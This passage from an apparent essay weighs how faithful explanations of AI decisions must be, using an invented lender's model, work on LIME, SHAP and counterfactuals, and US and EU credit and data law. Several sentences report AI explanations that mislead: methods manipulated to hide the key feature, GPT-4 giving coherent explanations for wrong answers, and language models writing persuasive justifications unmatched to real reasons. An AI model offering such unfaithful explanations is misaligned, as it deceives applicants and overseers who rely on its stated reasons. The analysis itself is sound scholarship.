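Someone who reasons from the wide fit gets all four answers wrong. But the wide fit matches the model on the other twelve combinations, so its fidelity over all sixteen is 75%.

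*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a definition of error that accounts for both figures. It treats an explanation *e* as a simple model that answers a chosen set of causal questions about a system *C*. The error is the average gap between its answers and the true ones:

$$R(e) = E_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here *q*(*C*) is the true answer to question *q*, $S_e(q)$ is the answer derived from the explanation, *D* measures the difference between them, and μ is the weight given to each question. If a wrong decision counts as 1, the wide fit has an error of ¼ over all sixteen combinations and 1 over the four questions in the table. An error rate therefore means little unless we know which questions it covers.

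Páez is less favourable to LIME than Fleisher is. He thinks changing inputs and watching the outputs supports only weak generalizations, and he prefers surrogates that describe the whole model, such as a small decision tree. He also sees a legal problem with treating the black box as an oracle, because people who know only its past accuracy cannot settle who is to blame if it makes a harmful decision.

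Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that an approximate explanation can still give insight if its users keep an "awareness of departure", meaning that they know where and how it diverges from the truth. In Oh's main example, researchers trained models to recognize type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue, then used post-hoc methods to find out what the models relied on. The best model relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures rather than the beta cells that had dominated theories of the disease. The explanations also suggested that fat cells lie closer to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured these distances and tested the association statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

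Oh limits the defence to scientific uses of models that researchers can access, and leaves open how to measure an acceptable departure. Oh also argues that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a black box. This comparison does not help the refused applicant, because the lender's original formula, though a simplified account of who defaults, stated exactly why the lender refused her.

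### Good idealizations and deceptive ones

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that a false explanation can be useful and asks what separates a useful falsehood from a deceptive one. She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model cut off nitrogen from roads at 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The cut-off did not last, because it put too much of the blame on farms.

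Both models contain falsehoods, but the one in the gas law hardly affects the quantities that the law relates. Physicists can check this with the virial equation, which adds the effects of molecular interactions term by term:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

*B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas *n*/*V* is small, so the extra terms are close to zero. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, they change the result by about half a percent. But people wanted to know how much of the pollution came from roads and how much from farms, and the 5 km cut-off changed that answer.

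SIDEs (separating idealizations from deceptive explanations) is a method for examining an explanation in stages. The idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages do not fit together.

The case for approximate explanations starts from the explanation's purpose. An engineer may be looking for errors, while an applicant may want to understand a refusal or reverse it. Purpose is already a difficulty for LIME, because its inventors wanted it to establish trust, and people trust for different reasons in different settings. Patients often trust a diagnosis they do not understand, but in other settings people trust a decision only if they understand the reasoning behind it.

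Next, Sullivan asks what kind of idealization the method uses and what justifies it. As a working hypothesis, she adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's standard that a model may leave out or distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She turns this standard into rules that researchers could test. In the table, *b* is the black box, *e* is the explanatory model, *X* is the full set of inputs and $I_e$ is the set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

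| Rule | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Map | $b(x) = e(x)$ for all *x* | The two models give the same output for every case |
| Elimination | $b(X - Y) = b(X)$ for all $Y \subset I_e$ | Removing supposedly irrelevant inputs leaves the decision unchanged |
| Prob | $P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$ for all *x* | Another rule holds with a probability above some threshold *t* |

The wide fit breaks the map rule because it gets four decisions wrong. The narrow fit satisfies the rule for decisions but not for scores. But the elimination rule, unlike the map rule, applies to the reasons an explanation gives.

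Suppose the lender's letter has room for two reasons. A letter based on the wide fit or on Shapley values lists delinquency and inquiries, so it treats the short history as irrelevant. It fails because removing the short history turns the refusal into an approval. A letter based on the narrow fit lists short history and high utilization, and it fails too, because removing delinquency and inquiries together lowers the score to −2. If there is room for a third reason, the letter based on the narrow fit adds delinquency and passes, because the applicant would score 1.0 without the inquiries. A letter based on Shapley values still fails, because it has to omit either short history or high utilization.

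A letter that listed short history, high utilization and inquiries would also pass. Páez observes that a black box usually has many equally accurate surrogates. He concludes that these surrogates are not idealizations in Strevens's sense, because an idealization would have to identify the one set of factors that made the difference. In the lender's case, having several good answers seems less of a problem than he thinks, since both letters give a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. However, the lender can choose whether to mention the delinquency or the inquiries.

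Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail as idealizations of this kind. In a comparison she cites, the best explanation method agreed with the black box in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. She thinks a probabilistic rule may suit engineers looking for errors or bias, but users may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly. She infers that the methods do not reliably satisfy it, because small changes to the input can alter their explanations and people can manipulate those explanations to hide the most important feature.

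The map rule seems a poor test of SHAP because SHAP describes only the applicant's case. Elimination is a better test, and SHAP fails it in the example of the invented lender.

The last stage is presentation. The gas law works partly because physicists know which parts of it are idealized, while many people who receive explanations of AI decisions know little about machine learning. An explanation that satisfies every rule can still mislead them if they do not learn its limits. Sullivan recommends user studies to find out whether they do.

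Counterfactual explanations fail her tests for another reason. Developers often present them as accounts of the model, but their purpose is recourse, or advice on how to get a better decision. Sound advice requires knowing how a change in one part of a person's life affects the others, and most of these methods ignore such connections. Advice also leaves out anything the person cannot change, even if it was the main reason they were refused.

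Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Shapley values and counterfactuals together would draw the refused applicant's attention to all four of her faults, but the two methods would rank them in nearly opposite orders. Sullivan warns that multiple explanations can confuse people, and thinks combining methods may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

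### From the model to the world

These tests mostly concern what an explanation gets right about the model. Scientists often want to learn about the world, an ambiguity that Watson pointed out. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together show how a phenomenon works, even if both are perfect. They write the chain as *f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*, in which the model *h*\* approximates the phenomenon *f*, and the explanation *g*\* approximates the model. In outline, they argue:

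1. Reliability depends only on whether the model's predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes.
2. Faithfulness depends only on whether the explanation matches the model.
3. Two models can make the same correct predictions by different internal means, only one of which resembles the way the phenomenon works.
4. Both models are then perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation.
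5. A scientist has the same grounds for believing either explanation, but only one describes the phenomenon's structure.
6. So reliability and faithfulness do not justify a claim about that structure.

A scientist who happened to have the right model would believe something true, but only by luck.

A study of networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays shows a simpler version of the problem. The networks did well on test images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Explanations of their predictions correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. These markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources.

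Testing at more hospitals exposes a false clue only if the clue fails at one of them. Oh and Jin imagine a model that responds to how patients lie for the X-ray, in a world where sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones. The model would pass every test on ordinary patients. Someone would have to X-ray a sick patient in a healthy patient's position to expose the problem, and would first need a reason to suspect that position affects the model's output.

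Scientists could instead build causal knowledge into the model. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the scientists, not from reliability or faithfulness. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, given support from outside the model. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, likewise argue that these methods can aid scientific understanding when researchers make the results testable. The diabetes study fits both accounts because the researchers then measured the fat cells.

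The argument seems sound, but it doesn't apply to explanations of the model. The X-ray networks did rely on the markers, and their developers needed to know that. An explanation of why the lender's model refused the applicant could be accurate even if the model predicted default badly. Models are also easier to test than diseases, because a lender can run any made-up file through its model, while a hospital may never see a sick patient lying in the same position as a healthy one.

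### Whether anyone can know the departures

Anyone with the formula can use a little arithmetic to show that the narrow fit is a good guide to the refused applicant's case and the wide fit is a bad one. Without the formula, the lender has no such simple check. Knoks and Raleigh point out that a scientist who simplifies a physical process chooses what to leave out, and so has a reasonable idea of how much it matters. With a neural network, nobody has this independent knowledge of what the explanation omits. Knoks and Raleigh do not object in principle to simplified explanations, but they think the worry about false understanding will persist until researchers can tell useful simplifications from oversimplifications. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), most surrogate models now in use lack rigorous assurances of this kind.

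The lender can still learn something by running the black box. Suppose the model has fifty yes-or-no inputs and the letter names three. The lender could use 47 runs to check whether removing any one of the other inputs would change the decision, and one more run to check the effect of removing them all. Reporting these results in the letter would give the applicant some of the awareness that Oh asks for, though the full elimination test, which covers every subset of those inputs, would still take far too many runs.

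A scientist can often do without this knowledge of each case. She can use an average error rate to decide how far to rely on a method, and a later experiment may expose the mistake if one explanation misleads her. The refused applicant has only one letter about one decision, and she cannot run the model herself. Unless the lender checks her case and reports the result, she will find a two-reason letter based on the wide fit just as convincing as one based on the narrow fit, although only the narrow-fit letter names a change that would by itself get her the loan.

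## The case that people need a justification more than an account of the model

A letter that correctly tells the refused applicant what change would have got her approved still doesn't tell her whether the lender had the right to refuse her. Some legal scholars think she needs to know this more than how the model works. They want the lender to give her a justification, an argument that its decision was lawful and right. On this view, a close match between explanation and model is the wrong goal, or only part of the right one.

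### Three kinds of reasons

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) uses a distinction from philosophy to clarify what the law requires.

- Explanatory reasons are the facts that brought about a result. The applicant's four faults gave her a score of 3.5, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.
- Motivating reasons are what the decision-maker believed and wanted. The lender's managers believed that people with such records seldom repay, and they wanted to avoid losses.
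- Normative reasons count in favour of a decision, whether or not anybody had them in mind. A 97% chance of default is a good reason not to lend, provided the law allows the lender to use the records behind that figure.

In law, an explanation describes the explanatory or motivating reasons for a decision, while a justification gives normative reasons and assesses the decision against a standard outside the system. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues take this distinction from the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, who holds that justifying an automated decision means showing that it was correct, lawful and fair, as well as explaining its logic.

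A perfectly faithful explanation can describe an unlawful decision. Suppose the lender adds 1 point to every woman's score, although the law forbids creditors to discriminate by sex. The applicant's neighbour, who has only a delinquency and many inquiries, got her loan with a score of −0.5. The extra point would raise her score to 0.5, so the lender would refuse her. It could send her the whole formula with her own numbers filled in, which would explain the decision exactly and be easy to read, but the decision would still be illegal.

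The neighbour can at least see what to complain about, but other faults would not show up in any account of the model. If the lender had obtained its records of inquiries unlawfully, the original formula would still produce the same scores in the same way. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues therefore expect a justification to cover matters such as whether the developers collected the training data lawfully.

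### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A chemist may think of a molecule's structure in a dream, but she has to defend it with experiments. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies this distinction to credit scoring. He draws partly on the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who argued that intuition and bias may influence a judge's decision, but the written judgment has to rest on legal sources. Nobody expects a judge to publish a record of her brain activity, but Górski thinks explainable AI often gives people something similar.

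He also compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish court may depart from an expert's opinion, though it rarely does. Even when the court agrees, it cannot justify its judgment merely by reporting that an expert has decided the matter. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a score.

Górski describes a justification as setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connecting them by argument. The invented lender might write that the applicant's file shows a late payment and balances near her credit limits, that credit law permits it to consider both, that borrowers with similar files have seldom repaid, and that she may dispute any entry. The lender could do this without disclosing how the model works. Górski thinks that a consumer could not act even on the source code and the exact weights until somebody connected them to her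 situation.

In support, Górski cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. The lawyers were used to facts, arguments and evidence, and they were unsure what to make of passages in which the software had marked the words that most influenced its classification. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. These studies support the complaint about technical explanations, but Górski reports no test of whether applicants would do better with a justification. The comparison with neurons also seems too broad. It fits a list of a hundred million weights, but an applicant can use an account of the lender's model such as "your short history counted against you only because your utilization was high."

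Górski suggests that large language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. This would make justifications cheap to produce, but a language model can write a persuasive letter whether or not it matches the lender's reasons.

### What reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, see persuasiveness as the main danger. They identify four purposes for which the law requires reasons, and consider whether explanations of AI decisions can serve each of them for the people affected.

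| Purpose | How reasons serve it when a person decides | Whether explainable AI can serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Better and fairer decisions | Having to write reasons makes people slower and more careful | Largely no, because a model feels no such pressure |
| Due process | The person affected learns what to challenge, and a reviewer gets a record | Not at present, because the output is hard to read and may be unreliable |
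| Respect for human agency | Giving reasons acknowledges both sides as people who can reason | Not for the decision-maker, and doubtful for the person affected |
| Authority of the decision-maker | People more readily accept a decision that comes with reasons | Yes, perhaps better than human reasons |

On due process, they argue that methods like SHAP give experts a clue to follow up, but that most people could not read their charts. The two sides of a decision also have opposed interests. A loan applicant, for example, wants to change the outcome, while the lender wants it to stand and can choose or manipulate the explanation.

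The last row troubles Wasserman Rozen and colleagues because people may accept an explanation that doesn't deserve it. They cite an early study of GPT-4, which found that the model could give coherent explanations for wrong or nonsensical answers. They also cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request if it came with an empty justification. A 2017 survey of several hundred papers found that researchers were increasingly studying how explanations could persuade users or raise their trust, while interest in transparency had levelled off or fallen. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, though they admit that they have no alternative.

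Their argument about the first purpose seems too quick, because the people who build a model can feel pressure even though the model cannot. If the lender had to tell every woman it refused that it had added a point for her sex, its managers would probably remove the point before sending any letters. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention possible effects on designers but expect them to be small. The effect depends on faithfulness, since a lender that could leave the point out of its letters would have much less reason to remove it from the formula.

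### The argument for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think people can get much of what they need without learning how a model works, though they do not ask for a full justification either. They think a counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan if your utilization had been low" tells a refused applicant enough to act. If the utilization figure is wrong, she can prove it and ask for a new decision. Otherwise, she can pay down her cards and apply again.

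The lender's counterfactual has to match the model on only two outputs, the refusal for the applicant's actual file and the approval for the edited one. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign approval or refusal to the sixteen combinations of four faults, and the counterfactual is true under all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 that give those two outputs. The lender can therefore give a true counterfactual while revealing almost nothing about its formula, and an auditor can check the counterfactual by running the model twice.

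The narrow match can be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it is a poor basis for checking whether a decision was lawful. The neighbour, who scores 0.5 under the discriminatory formula, would get her loan if any one of the delinquency, the inquiries, or the point for being a woman were removed. The lender can therefore truthfully tell her about the delinquency and never mention her sex.

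### What legal experts made of the explanations

For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts to judge counterfactuals and other technical explanations. They contacted about thirty specialists in EU data protection law and AI. Nine completed a valid questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

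In the questionnaire, each expert played the internal legal adviser of a bank that had refused two customers. The researchers had trained the bank's model, a random forest that combines many decision trees, on German credit records. It had predicted a high risk for both customers, correctly for one and wrongly for the other. Every expert saw a chart of global SHAP values, which average each input's contribution over many customers. Each also saw two of three kinds of explanation for the individual decision: SHAP values for that customer, a table of counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules from the LORE method, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite.

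The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They thought the global chart inadequate for contesting a decision or checking whether it was lawful and fair. A small majority of those who saw the DiCE counterfactuals thought a customer could use them to contest a refusal, but they did not think she could use them to check its lawfulness. The experts split evenly on whether individual SHAP values would help a customer contest the decision, and strongly doubted they would help her check its lawfulness. Only four people assessed LORE, and their opinions varied widely. The answers hardly differed between cases where the model had been right about the customer and cases where it had been wrong.

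Experts in two of the interviews argued prominently for adding a justification. One participant said that explanations are for understanding causes and are "not meant for lawfulness".

These results come from very few people, mostly academics, found through the researchers' own professional network. The researchers also admit to asking some leading questions. But they had told the experts to assume the bank's explanations were truthful, so the doubts about lawfulness did not arise from suspicion that the explanations failed to match the model. Some of the doubts may have come from poor presentation, since the experts asked for plain text alongside the charts. Better text would help a customer read a SHAP value, but she would still need to know which uses of her data the law allows.

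### Four theories of fair procedure

If people need explanations mainly to contest decisions, how faithful those explanations must be depends on why contesting decisions is valuable. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) uses four theories of procedural justice to work this out for courts where AI assists the judge.

The utilitarian theory weighs costs and benefits. In Richard Posner's version, developed for law and economics, the best procedure minimizes the combined cost of wrong decisions and the procedure itself. A faithful explanation is worth providing if correcting the errors it exposes saves more than the explanation costs. Suppose the invented lender spends $20 per letter to put faithful reasons in 10,000 refusal letters, and 50 people use them to overturn a mistaken refusal. The reasons cost $200,000 in total, so they are worthwhile only if the average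 correction is worth more than $4,000. A utilitarian could accept an opaque model with unfaithful explanations if it saved enough work, especially in minor cases.

Ronald Dworkin rejected that kind of trade. He held that a person with the law on her side is entitled to win, even if society loses by it. In his view, she has no right to the most accurate procedure possible, but a wrong judgment does her a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot offset. On this theory, a litigant needs a faithful explanation because she cannot find the model's real errors with a false one. Accuracy still comes first, however, so an opaque model would be preferable if faithful explanations required a simpler one that led to substantially more wrong judgments.

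Dignitarian theories value the procedure for its own sake because it respects people as rational agents who take part in decisions about their lives. A litigant can debate the judge's stated reasons for relying on an AI system without knowing exactly what the system computed. Metikoš and van Domselaar draw here on an earlier article by Zerilli and colleagues, who see a double standard in demanding more of machines than of judges, whose judgments do not mention their moods or upbringing. A plausible approximation of what the system computed is therefore enough for these theories, though a court may not invent one.

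Relational theories start from real people, who depend on others and differ in money, time and technical knowledge. They hold that a fair procedure treats people as equals, is neutral, trustworthy and respectful, and gives them "voice", which means that officials listen attentively even when nothing a person says can change the outcome. Explanations must above all be understandable. But on the account Metikoš and van Domselaar use, officials can be trustworthy without being honest, as long as people feel that the officials care about them and want to be fair, so an unfaithful explanation could meet that standard.

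Metikoš and van Domselaar think this last result shows a danger in valuing procedure only for its own sake. A litigant could feel heard while a discriminatory system kept making the same mistakes. They keep the relational concern for people's actual abilities, but add that contesting a decision must be able to correct it. Explanations must therefore be specific to the case and faithful to the model, even if courts must sometimes use a less accurate, interpretable system to provide them. They suggest that litigants who can find errors might recover some of the lost accuracy, but they have no data on how much.

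### When a justification is a rationalization

The same danger is the main objection to replacing explanations with justifications. Suppose the neighbour's file also wrongly records a short credit history, which adds nothing to her score because her utilization is low. The lender still justifies the refusal by her short history, a lawful ground that many lenders use. She proves that her history is long, and the lender corrects the file and runs the model again. Her score is still 0.5, so the lender refuses her again. She has refuted the justification without affecting the decision, and the lender has never mentioned the point for being a woman.

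Defenders of justification can reply that appeals work even though judges may also have hidden motives. Where the law prescribes the result, this is often true. If a statute grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, a person can prove that she qualifies without knowing how an official or a model came to refuse her. But nobody has a general right to a loan, and much of what the law requires of a lender concerns how it decides, including which data it uses and whether it treats women and men alike. To justify a refusal on those points, the lender has to establish what its model did, so its justification needs a faithful explanation as one of its premises.

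Several of these authors accept that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues require explanations and justifications to be truthful, consider fidelity essential to that, and warn against explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. But they measure fidelity by the share of matching outputs, and a letter whose reasons are all false can pass that test. Metikoš and van Domselaar consider a faithful explanation only a first step, since many litigants lack the money, time or expertise to use it. Malgieri's definition requires the logic of a decision as well as its lawfulness. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues treat explanation as part of justification and reliability as a condition of due process, but doubt that current methods can provide either to ordinary people.

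Górski's position is less clear. He wants a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation, and he criticises technical explanations partly because they are not always faithful. But he sets no standard for how closely a justification must follow the way the model reached its output. Without one, he seems to have no basis for ruling out the lender's letter about the neighbour's short history.

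## What legislation and courts require

US credit law requires a lender to give its actual reasons for refusing credit. EU laws on automated decisions give people a right to an explanation but are less explicit about how closely it must match the way the decision was made, so courts and scholars have had to work that out. Public authorities have an older duty to give their real reasons, but it does not apply to private lenders.

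### US credit law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers both. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A creditor that uses a scoring system may cite only factors which that system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must name such a factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

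The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the creditor automatically rejects her because of a bankruptcy, for example, it must name the bankruptcy. A creditor also cannot simply pass on the key factors behind a credit score it bought from a credit bureau, because those factors explain the bureau's score and the applicant is entitled to the reasons for the creditor's decision.

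But the law requires much less of a match with the computation than with the factors. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that she had lived there too briefly. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. The invented lender could therefore comply by listing all four of the refused applicant's faults, without revealing that two of them count only in combination.

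A lender that wants a shorter list must decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary accepts two methods. The lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

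Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, but a short history has no separate score in the lender's formula. Treating the 4-point joint penalty as one factor avoids this problem. Suppose also that 40% of all applicants have the joint penalty, 10% have a delinquency and 20% have many inquiries. The approved applicants closest to the cut-off have a score of −0.5, and all of them have a delinquency and many inquiries but no joint penalty.

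| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint penalty | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Many inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The commentary permits two answers to why the applicant was refused. Comparing her with applicants who barely passed gives only one reason, the combination of a short credit history and high utilization, while comparing her with all applicants gives delinquency as the main reason.

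The choice matters more for the neighbour, whose score includes an unlawful point for being a woman. The applicants who just pass under that formula are all men with a delinquency and many inquiries, so she falls short of them only on sex. If half of all applicants are women, the comparison with everyone gives gaps of 2.7 for delinquency, 2.0 for inquiries and only 0.5 for sex. A notice with two reasons would omit her sex. The point would still be illegal, but the lender could argue that the notice was accurate.

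This would defeat one purpose of the rule. Congress expected that creditors who had to explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and learn how to improve their credit. Shanklin and colleagues read the commentary as requiring faithfulness to the model, partly because a creditor could otherwise give a harmless reason for a discriminatory refusal. That reading seems right, but the example shows that faithfulness to the model does not determine which of several true reasons are the principal ones.

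For three years the CFPB also had explicit guidance on black boxes. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) told creditors that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A creditor's failure to understand its own model was no defence. In an endnote, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations whose accuracy creditors must be able to validate, and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) told creditors not to tick reasons on its sample forms if doing so failed to inform applicants accurately.

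The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general grounds for the whole group and raised no specific objection to either circular. It wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

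The withdrawal did not change the notice duty, which rests on the statute and the regulation. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, whichever scoring system a creditor uses. But creditors no longer have a current CFPB document stating that a post-hoc explanation needs validation, and the bureau has said it will reduce enforcement.

In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B but left the notice duty unchanged. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes. The most important removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the ban on direct discrimination. The other two changes narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect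 on 21 July 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

The amendment reduces what an applicant can do with a faithful notice. The lender in the segregated town, whose model uses only the postcode, can truthfully give "postcode" as its reason. Before the change, an applicant could have used that reason to argue that the practice shut out a minority. Under the amended regulation, she would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their ethnicity, for example by choosing the postcode as a deliberate proxy.

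### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right to know what an organization does with her data. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions principal reasons or expressly requires the information to match how the decision was made.

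In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court rejected the argument that a credit agency only calculates scores and leaves the decision to the lender. It then had to decide what an agency must explain in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

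A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h) by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had done enough, and CK challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna.

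The Vienna court doubted the agency's account because the information CK had received suggested that her credit was good, while the assessment sent to the phone company had found her not creditworthy. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) also reports that she had a good score. The court therefore asked whether the agency had to disclose enough for her to check that its information was accurate. An expert appointed by the court had proposed a minimum disclosure that included the data processed, the formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value.

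The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, reports that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used.

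The word "actually" seems to require the explanation to match the procedure applied. The lender that decides based on utilization but cites inquiries in its explanation describes a procedure it never applied, so the explanation should fail even though it fits every past decision. Elsewhere in the judgment the Court was less demanding, suggesting that the Vienna court might find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which needs a much narrower match.

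The two passages have different consequences for the neighbour. A true counterfactual could leave out her sex, but she is also entitled to understand which of her data the lender used, and her sex is among them. The EU rule could reveal more than the US one because it does not let the lender omit less important inputs, but it could also reveal less because a long list of data would not show her what mattered most.

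The judgment did less to resolve the Vienna court's worry about accuracy. Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed that the information should let CK verify its accuracy and see an objective, causal link between the method and the result. The Court's formal ruling does not include this test. It requires an account of the procedure actually applied but does not specify how CK can check whether she has received one.

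The Court ruled that an agency claiming information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A judge may therefore be able to examine a formula that CK never sees. According to a CJEU press release, national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever access would endanger a trade secret, as an Austrian provision did.

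### The AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply if a loan officer genuinely considers the model's score before making the decision. The EU's AI Act covers many such cases. It classes certain uses of AI, including credit scoring, as high-risk and imposes explanation duties on both the companies that provide these systems and the organizations that use them ("deployers").

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, complain that the Act leaves unclear what counts as sufficiently transparent. Article 13 does not state that an explanation of an output must match the model's computation. A deployer can hardly interpret an output correctly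 from a false explanation, but a good approximation might be enough.

Article 86 applies when a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that seriously harms a person's interests. That person has a right to request "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The explanandum is therefore the institution's decision, with the model's score as one part of it. If a lender's officers approve whatever the model recommends, the lender would misdescribe the system's role by writing that the score was only one consideration among many. The article does not use the word "accurate", so an applicant would have to argue that a false explanation is not meaningful. That argument seems strong, but it does not establish how much detail about the model she can demand.

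Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed Article 13 and the other requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear whether the delay covers it.

### Real reasons from public authorities

Courts expected public authorities to give reasons long before these laws. The EU's treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. According to the Court of Justice, the statement must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people affected to understand it and for a court to review it. The court examines whether the reasons are correct separately, when it reviews the substance of the decision. A court can also annul a measure for misuse of powers if the evidence shows that an institution acted mainly for a purpose other than the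 one it stated. This doctrine requires the stated purpose to match the real one, but the person who alleges a mismatch has to produce the evidence.

Checking an explanation is difficult if nobody outside the authority can see how the system works. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people at higher risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators, so the court could not check the state's description of how SyRI worked. It held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court treated the inability to check as a defect in itself, without finding that the state had given a false explanation. This goes further than any of the rules on credit.

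In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court dealt with an explanation that people could check. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the record showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Justice Department sent its request only after the Commerce Department approached it.

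Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of five that the evidence "tells a story that does not match the explanation". The Court concluded that adding the question could be a reasonable choice on the evidence Ross had before him, but it sent the decision back to the department because the stated reason was contrived. For public agencies, this answers the question that Górski left open about how closely a justification must follow the way the decision was reached.

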